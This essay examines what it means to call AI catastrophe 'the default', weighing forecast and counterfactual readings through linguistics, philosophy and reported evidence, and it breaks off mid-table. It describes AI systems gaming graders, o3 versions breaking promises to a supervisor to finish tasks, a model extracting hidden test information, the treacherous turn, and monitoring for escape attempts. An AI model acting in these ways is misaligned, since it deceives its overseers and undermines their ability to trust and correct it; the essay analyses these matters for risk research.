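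To estimate the risk without transplants, van Geloven and colleagues used records of 2,045 Dutch patients, of whom 749 received a transplant and 1,470 died. They knew each patient's age and type of dialysis, and had measurements of other illnesses, body mass index and blood calcium taken every six months. Some of their estimates gave extra weight to patients who had not received a transplant although their measurements made one likely. These patients stood in for similar people who had received one. The range of 59–62% comes from using four methods on the same data.

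Even so, the estimate depends on three assumptions. The researchers must have measured everything that affected both the decision to treat and the chance of dying. A patient's untreated risk must be the same in a world without the treatment as in this one, which would be false if people lived more carefully knowing that no transplant was available. And the data must include both treated and untreated patients of every relevant kind. Clinical trials can help, because they assign treatment at random. *Treatment Drop-in* (Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia, 2021) describes a method that uses treatment effects from trials to correct predictions for patients who start treatment later.

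AI forecasters have no comparable data, because nobody has observed even one world that built superintelligence, let alone thousands, some with safety efforts and some without. Humanity has survived so far, but only alongside AI systems too weak to take over. Developers can run experiments in which they train one model with a safety method and a similar model without it, then compare how they behave. These experiments measure the effect of one method on current models, and somebody still has to argue that the effect would be similar in a system able to defeat humanity.

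Even complete records wouldn't be enough to calculate the risk with the effort removed. Suppose an observer could see whether people made the effort and whether catastrophe followed in all 10,000 futures in the first version of the example, but couldn't tell easy futures from hard ones. The 612 catastrophes without effort would still happen if something removed the effort everywhere, and the 3,588 futures that survived without effort would still survive. The other 5,800 could go either way, so by Tian and Pearl's limits, the risk with the effort removed could be anywhere from 6.1% to 64.1%. If the observer also knew that effort never raises the risk, the lower limit would rise to the forecast, 22.4%. To arrive at 54.8%, the observer would need to know which futures were hard and what happens in hard futures when nobody makes an effort. A kidney specialist can learn the equivalent from patients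 who were just as ill and never got a transplant, but an AI forecaster has to work it out from arguments like Cotra's.

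## Whether "default" means more likely than not

In 2025 Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse published a paper on the problems that very fast AI-driven progress could bring, such as new weapons and races for resources in space. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that one problem on their list, AI takeover, "trumps all the others because it is the default outcome". MacAskill and Moorhouse had also used the word, but with a condition, writing that there were reasonable arguments for expecting takeover by default "without concerted efforts to prevent it".

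Moorhouse replied that "default" means roughly what happens if nobody responds with targeted countermeasures, and doesn't have to mean "unconditionally likely". But he guessed that the word also implies some unconditional plausibility, perhaps 5% or more. Otherwise someone could misleadingly say that the default outcome of a road trip is that everyone dies, because that would happen if nobody steered out of oncoming traffic.

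The commenter's argument about priorities depends on a forecast. Moorhouse compared a person who puts takeover at 60% with one who puts it at 1%. If effort is equally effective everywhere, the first should value work against takeover 60 times as highly as the second does, and work on other problems about 0.4 times as highly (40/99). Either person could believe that takeover would happen without countermeasures. The commenter's forecast of about 90% if superintelligence arrives supports the conclusion much better than the word "default" does.

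### Four possible thresholds

A forecaster might put the chance of AI catastrophe at 40%, the chance that governments halt AI before it becomes dangerous at 35%, and the chance that people build superintelligence and keep it under control at 25%. If the halted futures would otherwise have split between catastrophe and control in the same proportion as the rest, the risk without a halt is 40/65, or about 62%. This forecaster could then call catastrophe the default if the word means more likely than not without a halt, but not if it means more likely than not overall.

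| What "catastrophe is the default" might mean | True for this forecaster? | What it implies about the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe will probably happen | No (40%) | Above 50% |
| Catastrophe is the single likeliest outcome | Yes | At least 1/n, if there are n outcomes |
| Catastrophe would probably happen without a halt | Yes (62%) | Nothing, unless we know how likely a halt is |
| Catastrophe is where things lead unless something gets in the way | The numbers don't settle it | Nothing |

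The second meaning is unstable because it depends on how the forecaster divides up the future. If we merge the two good outcomes into "no catastrophe", that outcome has a 60% chance and catastrophe is no longer the most likely. If we instead split catastrophe into extinction (22%, say) and survival under AI rule (18%), the most likely outcome is a halt, at 35%. The forecaster's beliefs are the same in each case. When there are only two outcomes, as in most arguments about "doom", the most likely one is the one above 50%.

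### Is 5% part of the meaning?

Moorhouse's floor is much lower than one half, but it would still rule out some uses of the word. The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished what a sentence means from what listeners infer when they consider why the speaker said it. "Some of the students passed" suggests that some failed, but that isn't part of its meaning, because a teacher can add "in fact, they all did" without contradiction.

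Moorhouse's 5% fails the same test. A technician can say that a router's default password is "admin" and add that every router in the building has a different one. On many trains, the brakes are on by default and air pressure holds them off, so they are off for most of a journey. Nobody would find these statements misleading. Likewise, someone could say that AI takeover is the default but has almost no chance of happening because every government has agreed to a halt. That claim would be surprising, but it wouldn't be a contradiction.

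Grice expected inferences of this kind to survive a change of wording, since they depend on what the speaker conveys and why. But in the road trip example, the wording matters. "If nobody steers out of oncoming traffic, we'll all die" is a truism, while "the default outcome of this trip is that we all die" is alarming, so the word "default" adds something. It most likely suggests which behaviour is ordinary. Steering is part of any road trip, so a trip without it isn't the default trip. A driving instructor can still call ending up in the ditch the default when explaining what a steering wheel is for, because the lesson is about what steering adds.

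Calling AI catastrophe the default would then suggest that preventing it takes more than people ordinarily do. People make special efforts less reliably than ordinary ones, so this gives a listener some reason to raise their forecast, but no reason to choose 5%.

A listener may also infer that the risk is likely enough to be worth mentioning, but how likely that is depends on the stakes. Passengers would want to hear about a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying on the trip, but not about the same chance of arriving late. An event that could kill everyone is worth mentioning even at a probability far below 5%.

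### Birds, bees and mosquitoes

Linguists have studied a similar problem in generics, sentences such as "birds fly" that make a general claim without indicating how many cases it covers. "AI catastrophe is the default" isn't a generic in form, but like the generic "civilizations that build superintelligence are destroyed by it", it allows exceptions without indicating how many.

In *Generics, Frequency Adverbs, and Probability*, the linguist Ariel Cohen starts from the idea that "birds fly" is true if an arbitrary bird has a probability above 0.5 of flying. Cohen gives "birds usually fly" the same threshold, and adds that both sentences suggest a probability well above it. Similarly, Binyamin Netanyahu won the 1996 Israeli election with a majority of less than 51%, so "most Israeli voters voted for Netanyahu" is true, but people sometimes criticize it as misleading. If "default" works like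 this, someone who forecasts catastrophe at 51% can truthfully call it the default, but listeners will probably assume the forecast is higher.

A majority isn't always enough to make a generic statement acceptable. Most books are paperbacks and most bees are sterile, yet "books are paperbacks" and "bees are sterile" both sound wrong. Cohen (2004), in *Generics and Mental Representations*, explains this by adding that a generic presupposes a homogeneous group, so the property must be more likely than not in every relevant subgroup. "Bees are sterile" fails this test because queen bees are not sterile.

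This condition affects the earlier example, in which making AI safe might be easy or hard. Without a safety effort, the risk of catastrophe was 54.8% overall, but only 2% if the problem was easy and 90% if it was hard. On Cohen's account, "AI without safety work usually leads to catastrophe" would be true, but the same sentence without "usually" would be unacceptable because it fails badly if the problem is easy. That may be why people who don't know how hard the problem is hesitate to call catastrophe the default. Christiano put the risk of takeover at 50% with no effort to avoid it, but said nobody had persuaded him it was a very strong default.

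Cohen's theory has more trouble with an event that happens only once, because it interprets these probabilities as frequencies over long imagined continuations of history. It doesn't matter that nobody has built superintelligence yet. "Mary handles the mail from Antarctica" can be true even if no such mail has ever come, because she would handle most of it if it did. But the continuations must contain enough cases to give a meaningful frequency. If someone tosses a coin once and then melts it, the frequency of heads is either 0 or 1. Similarly, if the first superintelligence kills everyone, people will never build a second, so there can't be a long series. We could imagine thousands of separate civilizations instead, but we have no observations of them to extrapolate from. The one-half threshold still makes sense if the probability is a degree of belief rather than a frequency.

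The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie has questioned whether generics need a majority. People accept "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" although fewer than 1% of mosquitoes do, an example from *Generic Generalizations*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry she co-wrote. She argues that people will generalize from a few cases when the feature is dangerous. If "default" worked the same way, people might call catastrophe the default at quite a low probability because it would be so bad.

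Cohen answers that some generics are comparisons. On his view, "Mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" is true because a mosquito is more likely to carry the virus than an arbitrary insect is. By that standard, "AI causes existential catastrophes" would require only that AI be more dangerous than comparable technologies, and Ord's forecasts of 1 in 10 for unaligned AI and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics would be enough. Leslie objects that if fleas also carried the virus, at a higher rate, and came to outnumber all other insects, mosquitoes would no longer be more likely to carry it than an arbitrary insect. But people could still catch it from a mosquito, so the mosquito sentence would still seem true. Similarly, inventing an even more dangerous technology would not make AI safer.

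Experiments support Leslie's view that people can accept a generic even when the percentage is low. When researchers told people what percentage of an unfamiliar kind of animal had a feature, people often accepted the generic at 50%, 30% or even 10%, especially if the feature was dangerous. But people who heard only the generic gave very high estimates, often 100%, of how many of the animals had the feature. If the same is true of AI, a speaker who thinks catastrophe has a 10% chance could call it the default, and a listener could conclude that it is nearly certain, without either of them misusing the word. These experiments were about animals, though, and people's estimates were more realistic for kinds they already knew.

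A rare feature also differs from an unlikely event. If 1% of ticks carry Lyme disease, the generic "ticks carry Lyme disease" still describes real ticks that can bite you. But a single event with a 1% chance of happening probably never will, so a claim about it may have nothing to describe. This makes it harder to justify calling catastrophe the default at 1% by pointing to mosquitoes.

### A threshold that nobody knows

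In a 2019 model described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tessler and Goodman keep the idea of a threshold but assume that neither the speaker nor the listener knows where it is. The listener considers every possible threshold, and so takes the sentence as stronger evidence for high numbers than for low ones. How much the sentence changes the listener's estimate depends on what they expected before hearing it.

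Their model is about how common a feature is within a kind, but we can try applying it to the probability of a single event. Suppose a listener thinks the chance of AI catastrophe is 0.1%, 10% or 90%, and finds 0.1% by far the most believable. If every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the chance that a probability p exceeds the threshold is p. So after hearing "catastrophe is the default", the listener multiplies their credence in each figure by that figure, then rescales the credences to add up to 100%.

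| Possible chance of catastrophe | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 9% | 47.6% |
| 90% | 1% | 47.6% |

The listener's overall probability of catastrophe rises from 1.9% to 47.6%. In the model, speakers use a sentence if it makes their own estimate more believable to the listener. A speaker whose estimate is 10% would therefore call catastrophe the default, since the listener's confidence in that estimate rises from 9% to 47.6%, while a speaker whose estimate is 0.1% would not. But the listener now finds 90% just as believable as 10%, and so expects far more risk than the speaker who believes 10% does.

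These results depend on the invented weights, but they show how "default" can convey information about probability without having a fixed threshold. They also help explain the road trip example, where passengers initially think a fatal crash is extremely unlikely. If the driver calls a fatal crash the default outcome, they will conclude that something is wrong with this trip, such as that the driver is drunk.

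### Normal but not likely

In *What Else Justification Could Be*, the philosopher Martin Smith argues that "normal" doesn't always mean "frequent". He describes a man named Tim who would always get home by six if long-running roadworks didn't keep delaying him. Tim is late more often than not. But it can still be true that he is normally home by six, because the roadworks explain every late arrival, while arriving by six doesn't need an explanation. Smith says that arriving by six then has "a privileged or default status".

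If the "default" is what happens unless something prevents it, AI catastrophe could be the default even if it was very unlikely. Someone might expect humanity to survive in 95 out of 100 possible futures, but think that in each of the 95 something has to prevent catastrophe, such as a treaty or a research breakthrough. Catastrophe would still be the default however often these countermeasures succeeded. This sense of "default" is close to the counterfactual reading, except that it doesn't require assigning a probability to catastrophe without the countermeasures.

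A high probability isn't enough to make one outcome more normal than another in Smith's sense either. He imagines a computer that picks its background colour at random, with a 999,999 in a million chance of blue and a one in a million chance of red. Bruce walks in and sees a blue screen. His eyes could deceive him, so the chance that he is right is lower than 999,999 in a million. But if he is wrong, there must be an explanation, such as a hallucination or a coloured light. If the computer picks red, no further explanation is needed, so blue isn't more normal than red, even though it is overwhelmingly likely before anyone looks.

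Smith's account separates two kinds of argument for AI catastrophe. Cotra describes a process in which training rewards deception, so an honest model would need a special explanation. Other arguments rely on how few possible goals are compatible with human survival. If training picked a goal at random, a harmless one would be luck and would need no special explanation. Catastrophe might then be 99% likely without being the default in Smith's sense. But most people would say that losing is the default outcome of buying a lottery ticket, so Smith's account captures only one use of "default".

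Smith's own topic is when a person is justified in believing something, which he thinks depends on normality. McGlynn, in *Justification as 'Would-Be' Knowledge*, argues against him and defends the traditional view that it depends on a high enough likelihood. In later work, Smith gives an example of a problem with that view. If someone tosses 100 fair coins, each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences is almost certain not to come up. A person who believes anything that is probable enough would believe of every sequence that it won't come up, although one has to.

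People can make a similar mistake about the ways humanity might survive, by concluding that catastrophe is more likely than not because each way will probably fail. Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways, such as a ban on research. If each has only a 20% chance of saving us when the previous ones have failed, the chance that all four fail is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. Catastrophe is then less likely than not, although it is still the most likely of the five outcomes.

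Because Smith's idea of normality doesn't depend on frequency, it can apply to something that happens only once. But people have to agree on what needs explaining. In Tim's case they can, because everyone can see the roadworks and anyone with a map can work out when he would get home without them. Agar expects control over AI to improve as part of ordinary progress, so for him catastrophe would need a special explanation. Calling catastrophe the default in Smith's sense assumes that Agar is wrong about this, and doesn't give him a reason to change his mind.

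### The normal setting

Computer scientists who model causes also define "default". *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) defines it as an assumption about what happens, or what is the case, when we have no additional information. If we hear only that Tweety is a bird, we assume that Tweety flies, but we drop the assumption if we learn that Tweety is a penguin.

Halpern and Hitchcock use defaults to explain why people disagree about causes. In one example, a homeowner is on holiday, the weather is hot and dry, the neighbour doesn't water the flowers, and the flowers die. They would have survived if it had rained or if the neighbour had watered them. Some philosophers think only the weather caused their death, while others also blame the neighbour. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that both sides can accept the same account of how flowers, water and weather interact, and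 that they disagree because they rank the possible situations differently by how normal they are. For instance, they may disagree about whether neighbours normally water each other's flowers.

*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) mentions a simpler version of this idea that Hitchcock and Hall had used earlier. Each variable in a causal model has a normal or default setting, and any other setting is abnormal. Suppose two people agree that superintelligence will cause a catastrophe if nobody makes a serious safety effort, and won't if somebody does. One thinks no effort is the normal setting, because companies usually release software first and fix it later. The other thinks a serious effort is normal, because governments regulate aircraft and medicines. The first will call catastrophe the default and the second won't, although they agree about how dangerous AI is.

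In this case, "default" expresses a view about what is normal for people to do. The word can apply even if superintelligence arrives only once, because one possible situation can be more normal than another without either being repeated. Halpern and Hitchcock rank situations by how normal they are, but deliberately leave open what should determine the ranking. Neighbours can rely on customs and promises, whereas people thinking about the first superintelligence have to borrow a standard from another industry. Catastrophe looks like the default by the standards of software, but not by those of aviation.

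### Bostrom's "plausible default outcome"

Bostrom's wording in *Superintelligence* is hard to reconcile with reading "default" as "more likely than not". He calls existential catastrophe "*a* plausible default outcome" of creating superintelligence, which allows for other default outcomes. Two outcomes that exclude each other can't both have a probability above one half, so on that reading there could be only one default.

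The phrase could instead mean that catastrophe is plausibly *the* default. Even if "default" then meant "more likely than not", Bostrom would be saying only that catastrophe is plausibly more likely than not. Suppose a reader thinks his argument has a 30% chance of being right, and that the chance of catastrophe is 90% if it is right and 5% if it is wrong. Their forecast is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 5%, or 30.5%. This reader can find it plausible that catastrophe is more likely than not while thinking that it probably won't happen.

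Bostrom hedges the steps of his argument similarly. He writes that the first superintelligence "may" shape the future and "could easily" have goals unlike ours. He uses "likely" for its reasons to acquire resources, but "could easily" for human extinction. Even "absent a special effort," he says only that the superintelligence "may" have a goal like calculating the digits of pi. So he doesn't commit to a probability above one half in that case either.

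Bostrom also introduces the phrase before he considers how people would respond. He then grants that it might seem incredible that anyone would release such a system without good reason to trust it, or that society wouldn't shut the project down. But he explains why an ordinary precaution could fail. Developers might test an AI in a closed environment and release it only if it behaved well, but a dangerous AI would have a reason to behave well until it was too strong to stop. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. The "special effort" he has in mind must therefore go beyond sensible testing. His claim best fits the counterfactual reading, with a baseline that already includes ordinary caution, and he doesn't attach a probability to it.

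The philosopher John Danaher uses stronger words in a series of blog posts about the book, where he takes the chapter's title to ask whether creating a superintelligent AI is "likely to create an existential risk". Something can be likely to create a risk of catastrophe without making catastrophe more likely than not. Building a dam, for example, is certain to create a risk of flooding downstream, even though the dam will probably never fail. In his own version of the conclusion, Danaher says only that such a system might be able to cause human extinction and might have a motive for actions that would cause it.

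Betz keeps "plausible" in the main thesis but makes a stronger claim in one of the supporting arguments, that a superintelligent system is "likely" to take control of all the Earth's resources and so cause human extinction. Anyone who reads only that argument will think that Bostrom makes a claim about probability. The outline of his reasoning in the magazine Quillette (2024) is worded even more strongly, with the default outcome given as "(very likely) doom". The words in brackets add a forecast that Bostrom's sentence doesn't make, since they would be unnecessary if "default" already meant "very likely".

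### Which threshold fits which reading

On the forecast reading, calling catastrophe the default most naturally means that its probability is above one half, because someone who says an event will happen usually thinks it more likely than not. A speaker may mean only that catastrophe is the most likely of several outcomes, but then has to list the others, because grouping them differently can make the claim false.

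On the counterfactual reading, "default" can mean more likely than not, but only under the stated baseline. Cotra's "more likely than not" is conditional in this way, as is MIRI's higher estimate of "upward of 90%" in the absence of an aggressive policy response. Other counterfactual claims set no probability threshold, such as Bostrom's, or Omohundro's about the drives of powerful AI systems. Someone could accept any of these claims and still put the overall chance of catastrophe below 5%.

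## What evidence bears on each reading

To learn whether AI would cause a catastrophe without countermeasures, researchers need evidence about systems that lack them. Most of the evidence people see comes from released models. Companies have trained these models to be honest and refuse harmful requests, and often add filters and monitoring. Tests of a released model therefore measure the model and its countermeasures together.

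If the product behaves well, the countermeasures may have worked, or the model might have behaved well anyway. Bad behaviour is more informative because it shows that the countermeasures weren't enough and, unless they backfired, that the model would have been at least as bad without them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and caught it using its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

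### A model without safety training

Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, also studied models closer to the counterfactual case. These were four versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from different stages of a training run that aimed to make the model more capable and included no safety training. The run used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The researchers wanted to know whether such training teaches a model to do whatever it expects the grader to reward, even when its developers or users want something else. They call this reward-seeking, and it resembles what Cotra calls playing the training game.

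Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeker and a well-meaning model behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Describing a conflict in the prompt doesn't reliably tell them apart. Given such a prompt, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code that users would prefer.

The researchers generated thousands of fake memos, news articles and academic papers about a world in which the grader rewards the opposite of what users prefer, and trained the models further on them. One copy of a model might learn that the grader rewards double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones, and another copy would learn the reverse. If each copy then used the quotation marks it had learned the grader rewards, the model was following the grader rather than the users.

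They repeated this with three harmless coding habits, and with OpenAI's leadership or invented European laws in place of the users. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader, whether it conflicted with the users, the leadership or the laws. The models' behaviour changed much less over the run when the conflict didn't involve the grader, such as one between users and OpenAI's leadership. Training seems to have made o3 more sensitive to the grader in particular.

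In another experiment, on honesty, one copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards honesty |
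|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any fake documents. Learning that the grader rewards finishing therefore changed little, while learning that the grader rewards honesty made the model keep its promise most of the time. The late version also responded much more strongly than the early one in a second test that tempted the model to falsify reports.

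These results support one step of Cotra's argument, that training can push a model towards pleasing whatever scores it. But they come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the trend was weak or mixed on some tests. The baseline is also harsher than Cotra's, in which Magma at least penalizes the lies it catches.

The results are far from evidence of catastrophe. An AI system can break a promise about a file editor to pass a test without having any aim that outlasts the task. For a takeover, AI systems would also need aims that controlling the world would serve and the ability to seize control, and people would have to fail to stop them. The experiments didn't test any of these conditions.

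Højmark and colleagues also didn't test how much of the reward-seeking would remain after safety training. They suspect that such training works less well on reward-seekers, because it may only teach them what the grader wants in particular settings. If that suspicion is wrong and ordinary safety training removes the tendency, their results are a reason to raise the probability of catastrophe without safety training, but give little reason to raise the forecast.

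### Shah's reasons for doubt

Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, gave an optimistic view in a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He thinks catastrophic misalignment is plausible enough to justify a lot of effort to prevent it, but he hasn't seen an argument strong enough to make him expect it "by default". In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he estimated the chance of catastrophe without action from longtermists at about 1 in 10.

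Some of his reasons are technical. He agrees with Cotra that developers could easily train AI systems to be deceptive without meaning to. But he expects developers to use reinforcement learning on tasks that last a week or a month at most, so the natural prediction is that a system will cheat to get a high score within that time. Taking over the world would be useful only for much longer-term goals. He can't rule out that short-term cheating will generalize into pursuing such goals, but he doesn't think this is the most likely result.

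The o3 results, which came out seven months later, fit Shah's prediction as well as Cotra's. Shah and Cotra would both expect a model trained on short tasks to seek the grader's approval. They disagree about what happens when systems become much more capable and work on longer tasks.

Shah is also unconvinced by experiments in which current models appear to scheme. In some, he thinks the model may be playing the part of an evil AI from science fiction. In others, the model deceives its developers to protect a value such as refusing harmful requests, and he thinks it is debatable whether that model is misaligned.

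His other main reason is that he expects many of the problems to show up before AI systems can take over, and expects people to do something about them. For example, researchers can already work on supervising systems that are hard to oversee, and on interpreting what happens inside them. He grants that a system might behave well until it was powerful enough to take over, so safety methods developed on weaker systems would also have to work on stronger ones.

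Shah treats how well current models behave as weak evidence about the future. He first worried about systems whose arguments people struggle to follow, or whose reasoning is too alien to monitor, and he thought AI had not reached that point in 2025.

If Shah's technical reasons are right, they lower both the forecast probability of catastrophe and the probability without countermeasures. His expectation that people will fix problems mainly lowers the forecast. In a summary of the interview, its host, Wiblin, says that, unlike Shah, most people in AI safety think AI systems will probably end up with catastrophically different goals from ours "without a massive effort". People could fix the problems, as Shah expects, even if that takes a massive effort, so only his technical reasons conflict with the majority view.

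Wiblin's main objection was that companies may not be able to fix problems quickly. Shah had explained that Google must produce one Gemini model that meets perhaps a hundred requirements, and that a change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly make something else worse. Wiblin asked whether such a fragile process would make it hard to respond to new dangers. Shah said it would to some extent, because the company can make only a few safety improvements at a time. It can change filters outside the model more easily, but they don't solve every problem.

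This objection is stronger if AI improves very fast. Shah expects progress to be smooth relative to the computing power and labour that go into it. But he also thinks AI may eventually speed up its own development so much that progress becomes very fast in calendar time. A problem could then appear in a system that was still too weak to take over, but the company could have only weeks to solve it.

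### Whether people will act

A forecast also depends on evidence about which countermeasures people will take. In the treaty example, lowering the chance of a treaty from 80% to 70% would raise the forecast from 10% to 12.5%, while the risk without a treaty would stay at 30%.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. 80,000 Hours noted that the new version of the company's safety policy mostly avoided the word "commitment". Before the change, Shah had argued in the interview that a company can always get out of a promise made in a blog post. He thought companies were right to stay flexible, because ideas about the best precautions keep changing. Still, the change gave forecasters who had relied on such promises a reason to rely on them less.

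Some signs that summer pointed in the other direction. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28. The letter had 1,324 signatures by the time the programmer Willison wrote about it on his blog. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They believe the world lacks these tools, Fortune (2026) reported. They were asking for preparation, not an immediate slowdown, as the blogger thezvi emphasizes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

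The letter could reasonably move a forecast either way. It makes a government response more likely, which should lower the forecast. But the signers know the technology well, so their alarm is evidence that the danger is serious, which should raise both the forecast and the counterfactual probability. In the easy-or-hard example, where people make an effort mostly when the problem is hard, learning that they are making an effort raises the forecast from 22.4% to 28%.

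Companies may also be unable to slow down even if they want to. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that increasingly agree a slowdown may be necessary but would lose out by slowing down alone. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should regulate itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public.

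At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and evaluators inside companies. The legislation would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and control the pace of the most advanced development. Amodei still opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. He thinks the risk depends heavily on what developers and governments do, so he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Anyone who agrees should expect the risk to be much higher without countermeasures than with good ones.

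Anthropic took some steps without a law requiring them. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. The company also postponed pre-training its next model until at least January to address safety and security concerns (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The delay is six weeks, and over 100 staff are moving to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

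These steps are better evidence than a proposal, because a company gives something up when it delays a model. They also show that a company can act without a promise, so one that no longer has a promise in place may still act. But six weeks is less than the two to nine months that the leading company spends on safety in Greenblatt's Plan C. It is also only one company's delay, and its rivals may use the time to catch up.

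A law would bind those rivals too, but Amodei has offered only an early outline. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic, although Lotz reports that OpenAI has echoed the call for guardrails. Governments have already done a little. Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and with advocating evaluators inside companies. This evidence could justify raising a forecast of modest countermeasures, but it gives much less reason to expect a halt.

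### What survival would show

Suppose people build very advanced AI and no catastrophe follows. How much this counts against the claim that catastrophe would have happened without countermeasures depends on what people did to prevent one. The easy-or-hard example shows that this can vary widely.

| | People made the effort | People made no effort |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the problem is hard, before the outcome is known | 93.1% | 14.3% |
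| Chance of survival if it is hard | 70% | 10% |
| Chance of survival if it is easy | 99% | 98% |
| Chance that the problem is hard, after survival | 90.5% | 1.7% |

People make the effort in 5,800 of the 10,000 futures and survive in 4,176 of those. The problem is hard in 3,780 of those 4,176, or 90.5%. Survival barely changes the estimated probability that the problem is hard, because people who make the effort usually survive even when it is hard.

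Without the effort, people survive in 3,588 futures, and the problem is hard in only 60 of them. Survival is then strong evidence that the problem is easy, because people rarely survive a hard problem without the effort.

If we also assume that the effort never causes a catastrophe, then it prevented a catastrophe in 3,244 of the 4,176 futures where people made the effort and survived, or about 78%. In the other 932, people would have survived without it, but they couldn't tell this from the outcome alone.

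The millennium bug led to a dispute of this kind. Before 2000, companies and governments spent heavily on fixing computers that stored years as two digits, and few serious failures followed. Sceptics pointed out that countries that had prepared much less also had few failures. Defenders of the spending answered that those countries had benefited from software repairs made elsewhere.

How strongly survival counts as evidence also depends on how well the effort was expected to work. Suppose the effort cuts the risk in hard futures only from 90% to 85%. Surviving with the effort would then lower the chance that the problem is hard from 93.1% to 67.2%, a much bigger drop. People who think ordinary safety work hardly helps should therefore change their minds more if humanity does that work and survives.

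Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone would die if anyone built superintelligence with techniques like today's, so surviving one would be strong evidence against them. It would be much weaker evidence against Cotra's claim, which assumes companies take only the most basic precautions. If a ban worked and nobody built superintelligence, survival would give us almost no evidence about either claim.

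One outcome doesn't test a forecast very well. Suppose we give equal credence to two forecasters, one who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and another who puts it at 50%. If humanity survives, our credence in the first should rise only from 50% to 64%.

### What could count against the counterfactual claim

A critic might say that this makes the counterfactual claim unfalsifiable. If catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to discuss it, and if it doesn't, people who believed the claim can credit countermeasures.

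The criticism is fair if the claim has no stated baseline. Someone who says that AI will cause a catastrophe "without serious effort" can decide afterwards that whatever people did was serious effort. Cotra's claim is easier to test because she describes the precautions in advance. If a company took only those precautions, built systems as powerful as she imagines, and nothing went wrong, that would be evidence against her claim, particularly if no company that took more care had similar systems to keep the first company's in check.

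Experiments can also test individual steps of the argument before anyone builds a system able to defeat humanity. Researchers could train models without safety measures on tasks that last months, then look for aims that extend beyond the tasks. If the models kept telling the truth when lying would earn more reward, Cotra's argument would lose an important step. Attempts to gain power for later use would count against Shah's argument from short tasks. Neither result would settle what a system able to defeat humanity would do.

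Another approach is to look for signs that countermeasures are stopping something. After a storm, the riverside town can check how far up the levee the water came. If the water never reached the levee, the town would have stayed dry without it. Companies can similarly monitor their AI systems for attempts to escape control. Shah wants them to treat these systems as untrusted insiders and audit anything suspicious. He says it would greatly change his mind if an audit caught a system planting a security flaw so that it could copy itself out of the company.

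If catching an attempt would raise our estimate of the danger, then finding none must lower it at least a little. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the problem is hard. If it is hard, there is a 50% chance that the systems hide well enough to escape monitoring and a 50% chance that monitoring catches an attempt. If it is easy, there is a 1% chance of a false alarm. When monitoring raises no alarm, the chance that the problem is hard falls to 43%. It would fall less if dangerous systems were better at hiding, and it wouldn't fall at all if an alarm were no more likely when the problem is hard than when it is easy.

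Evidence of danger could also change what people do. Shah thinks the biggest obstacle to a global pause is that people don't agree AI will take over, and that good scientific evidence would do the most to resolve that disagreement. If an AI were caught trying to escape, the estimated probability of catastrophe without countermeasures would rise, but the forecast probability could fall if the attempt frightened governments into taking effective countermeasures.

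## How conditional estimates come to be quoted as forecasts

Most people hear estimates of AI risk second-hand. An interviewer asks a question, an expert answers with a number, and others repeat it in summaries, tables and papers. If the condition was part of the question, the first person to repeat the answer can leave it out.

### Shah's 90%

In August 2019, Asya Bergal of AI Impacts interviewed Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley. Bergal asked how likely he thought it was that "by default things go well, without additional intervention by us", meaning safety research or something like it. Shah said it felt like "80 to 90%, 90%, maybe", but added that 90% also felt far too confident because nobody can predict the future.

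That October, AI Impacts published the transcript with a summary, and Bergal (2019) described the interview in a short blog post, *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*. The 90% means something different in each place.

| | What has a 90% chance | Whose extra effort is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Question in the interview | Things go well | "Us", doing safety research or something like it |
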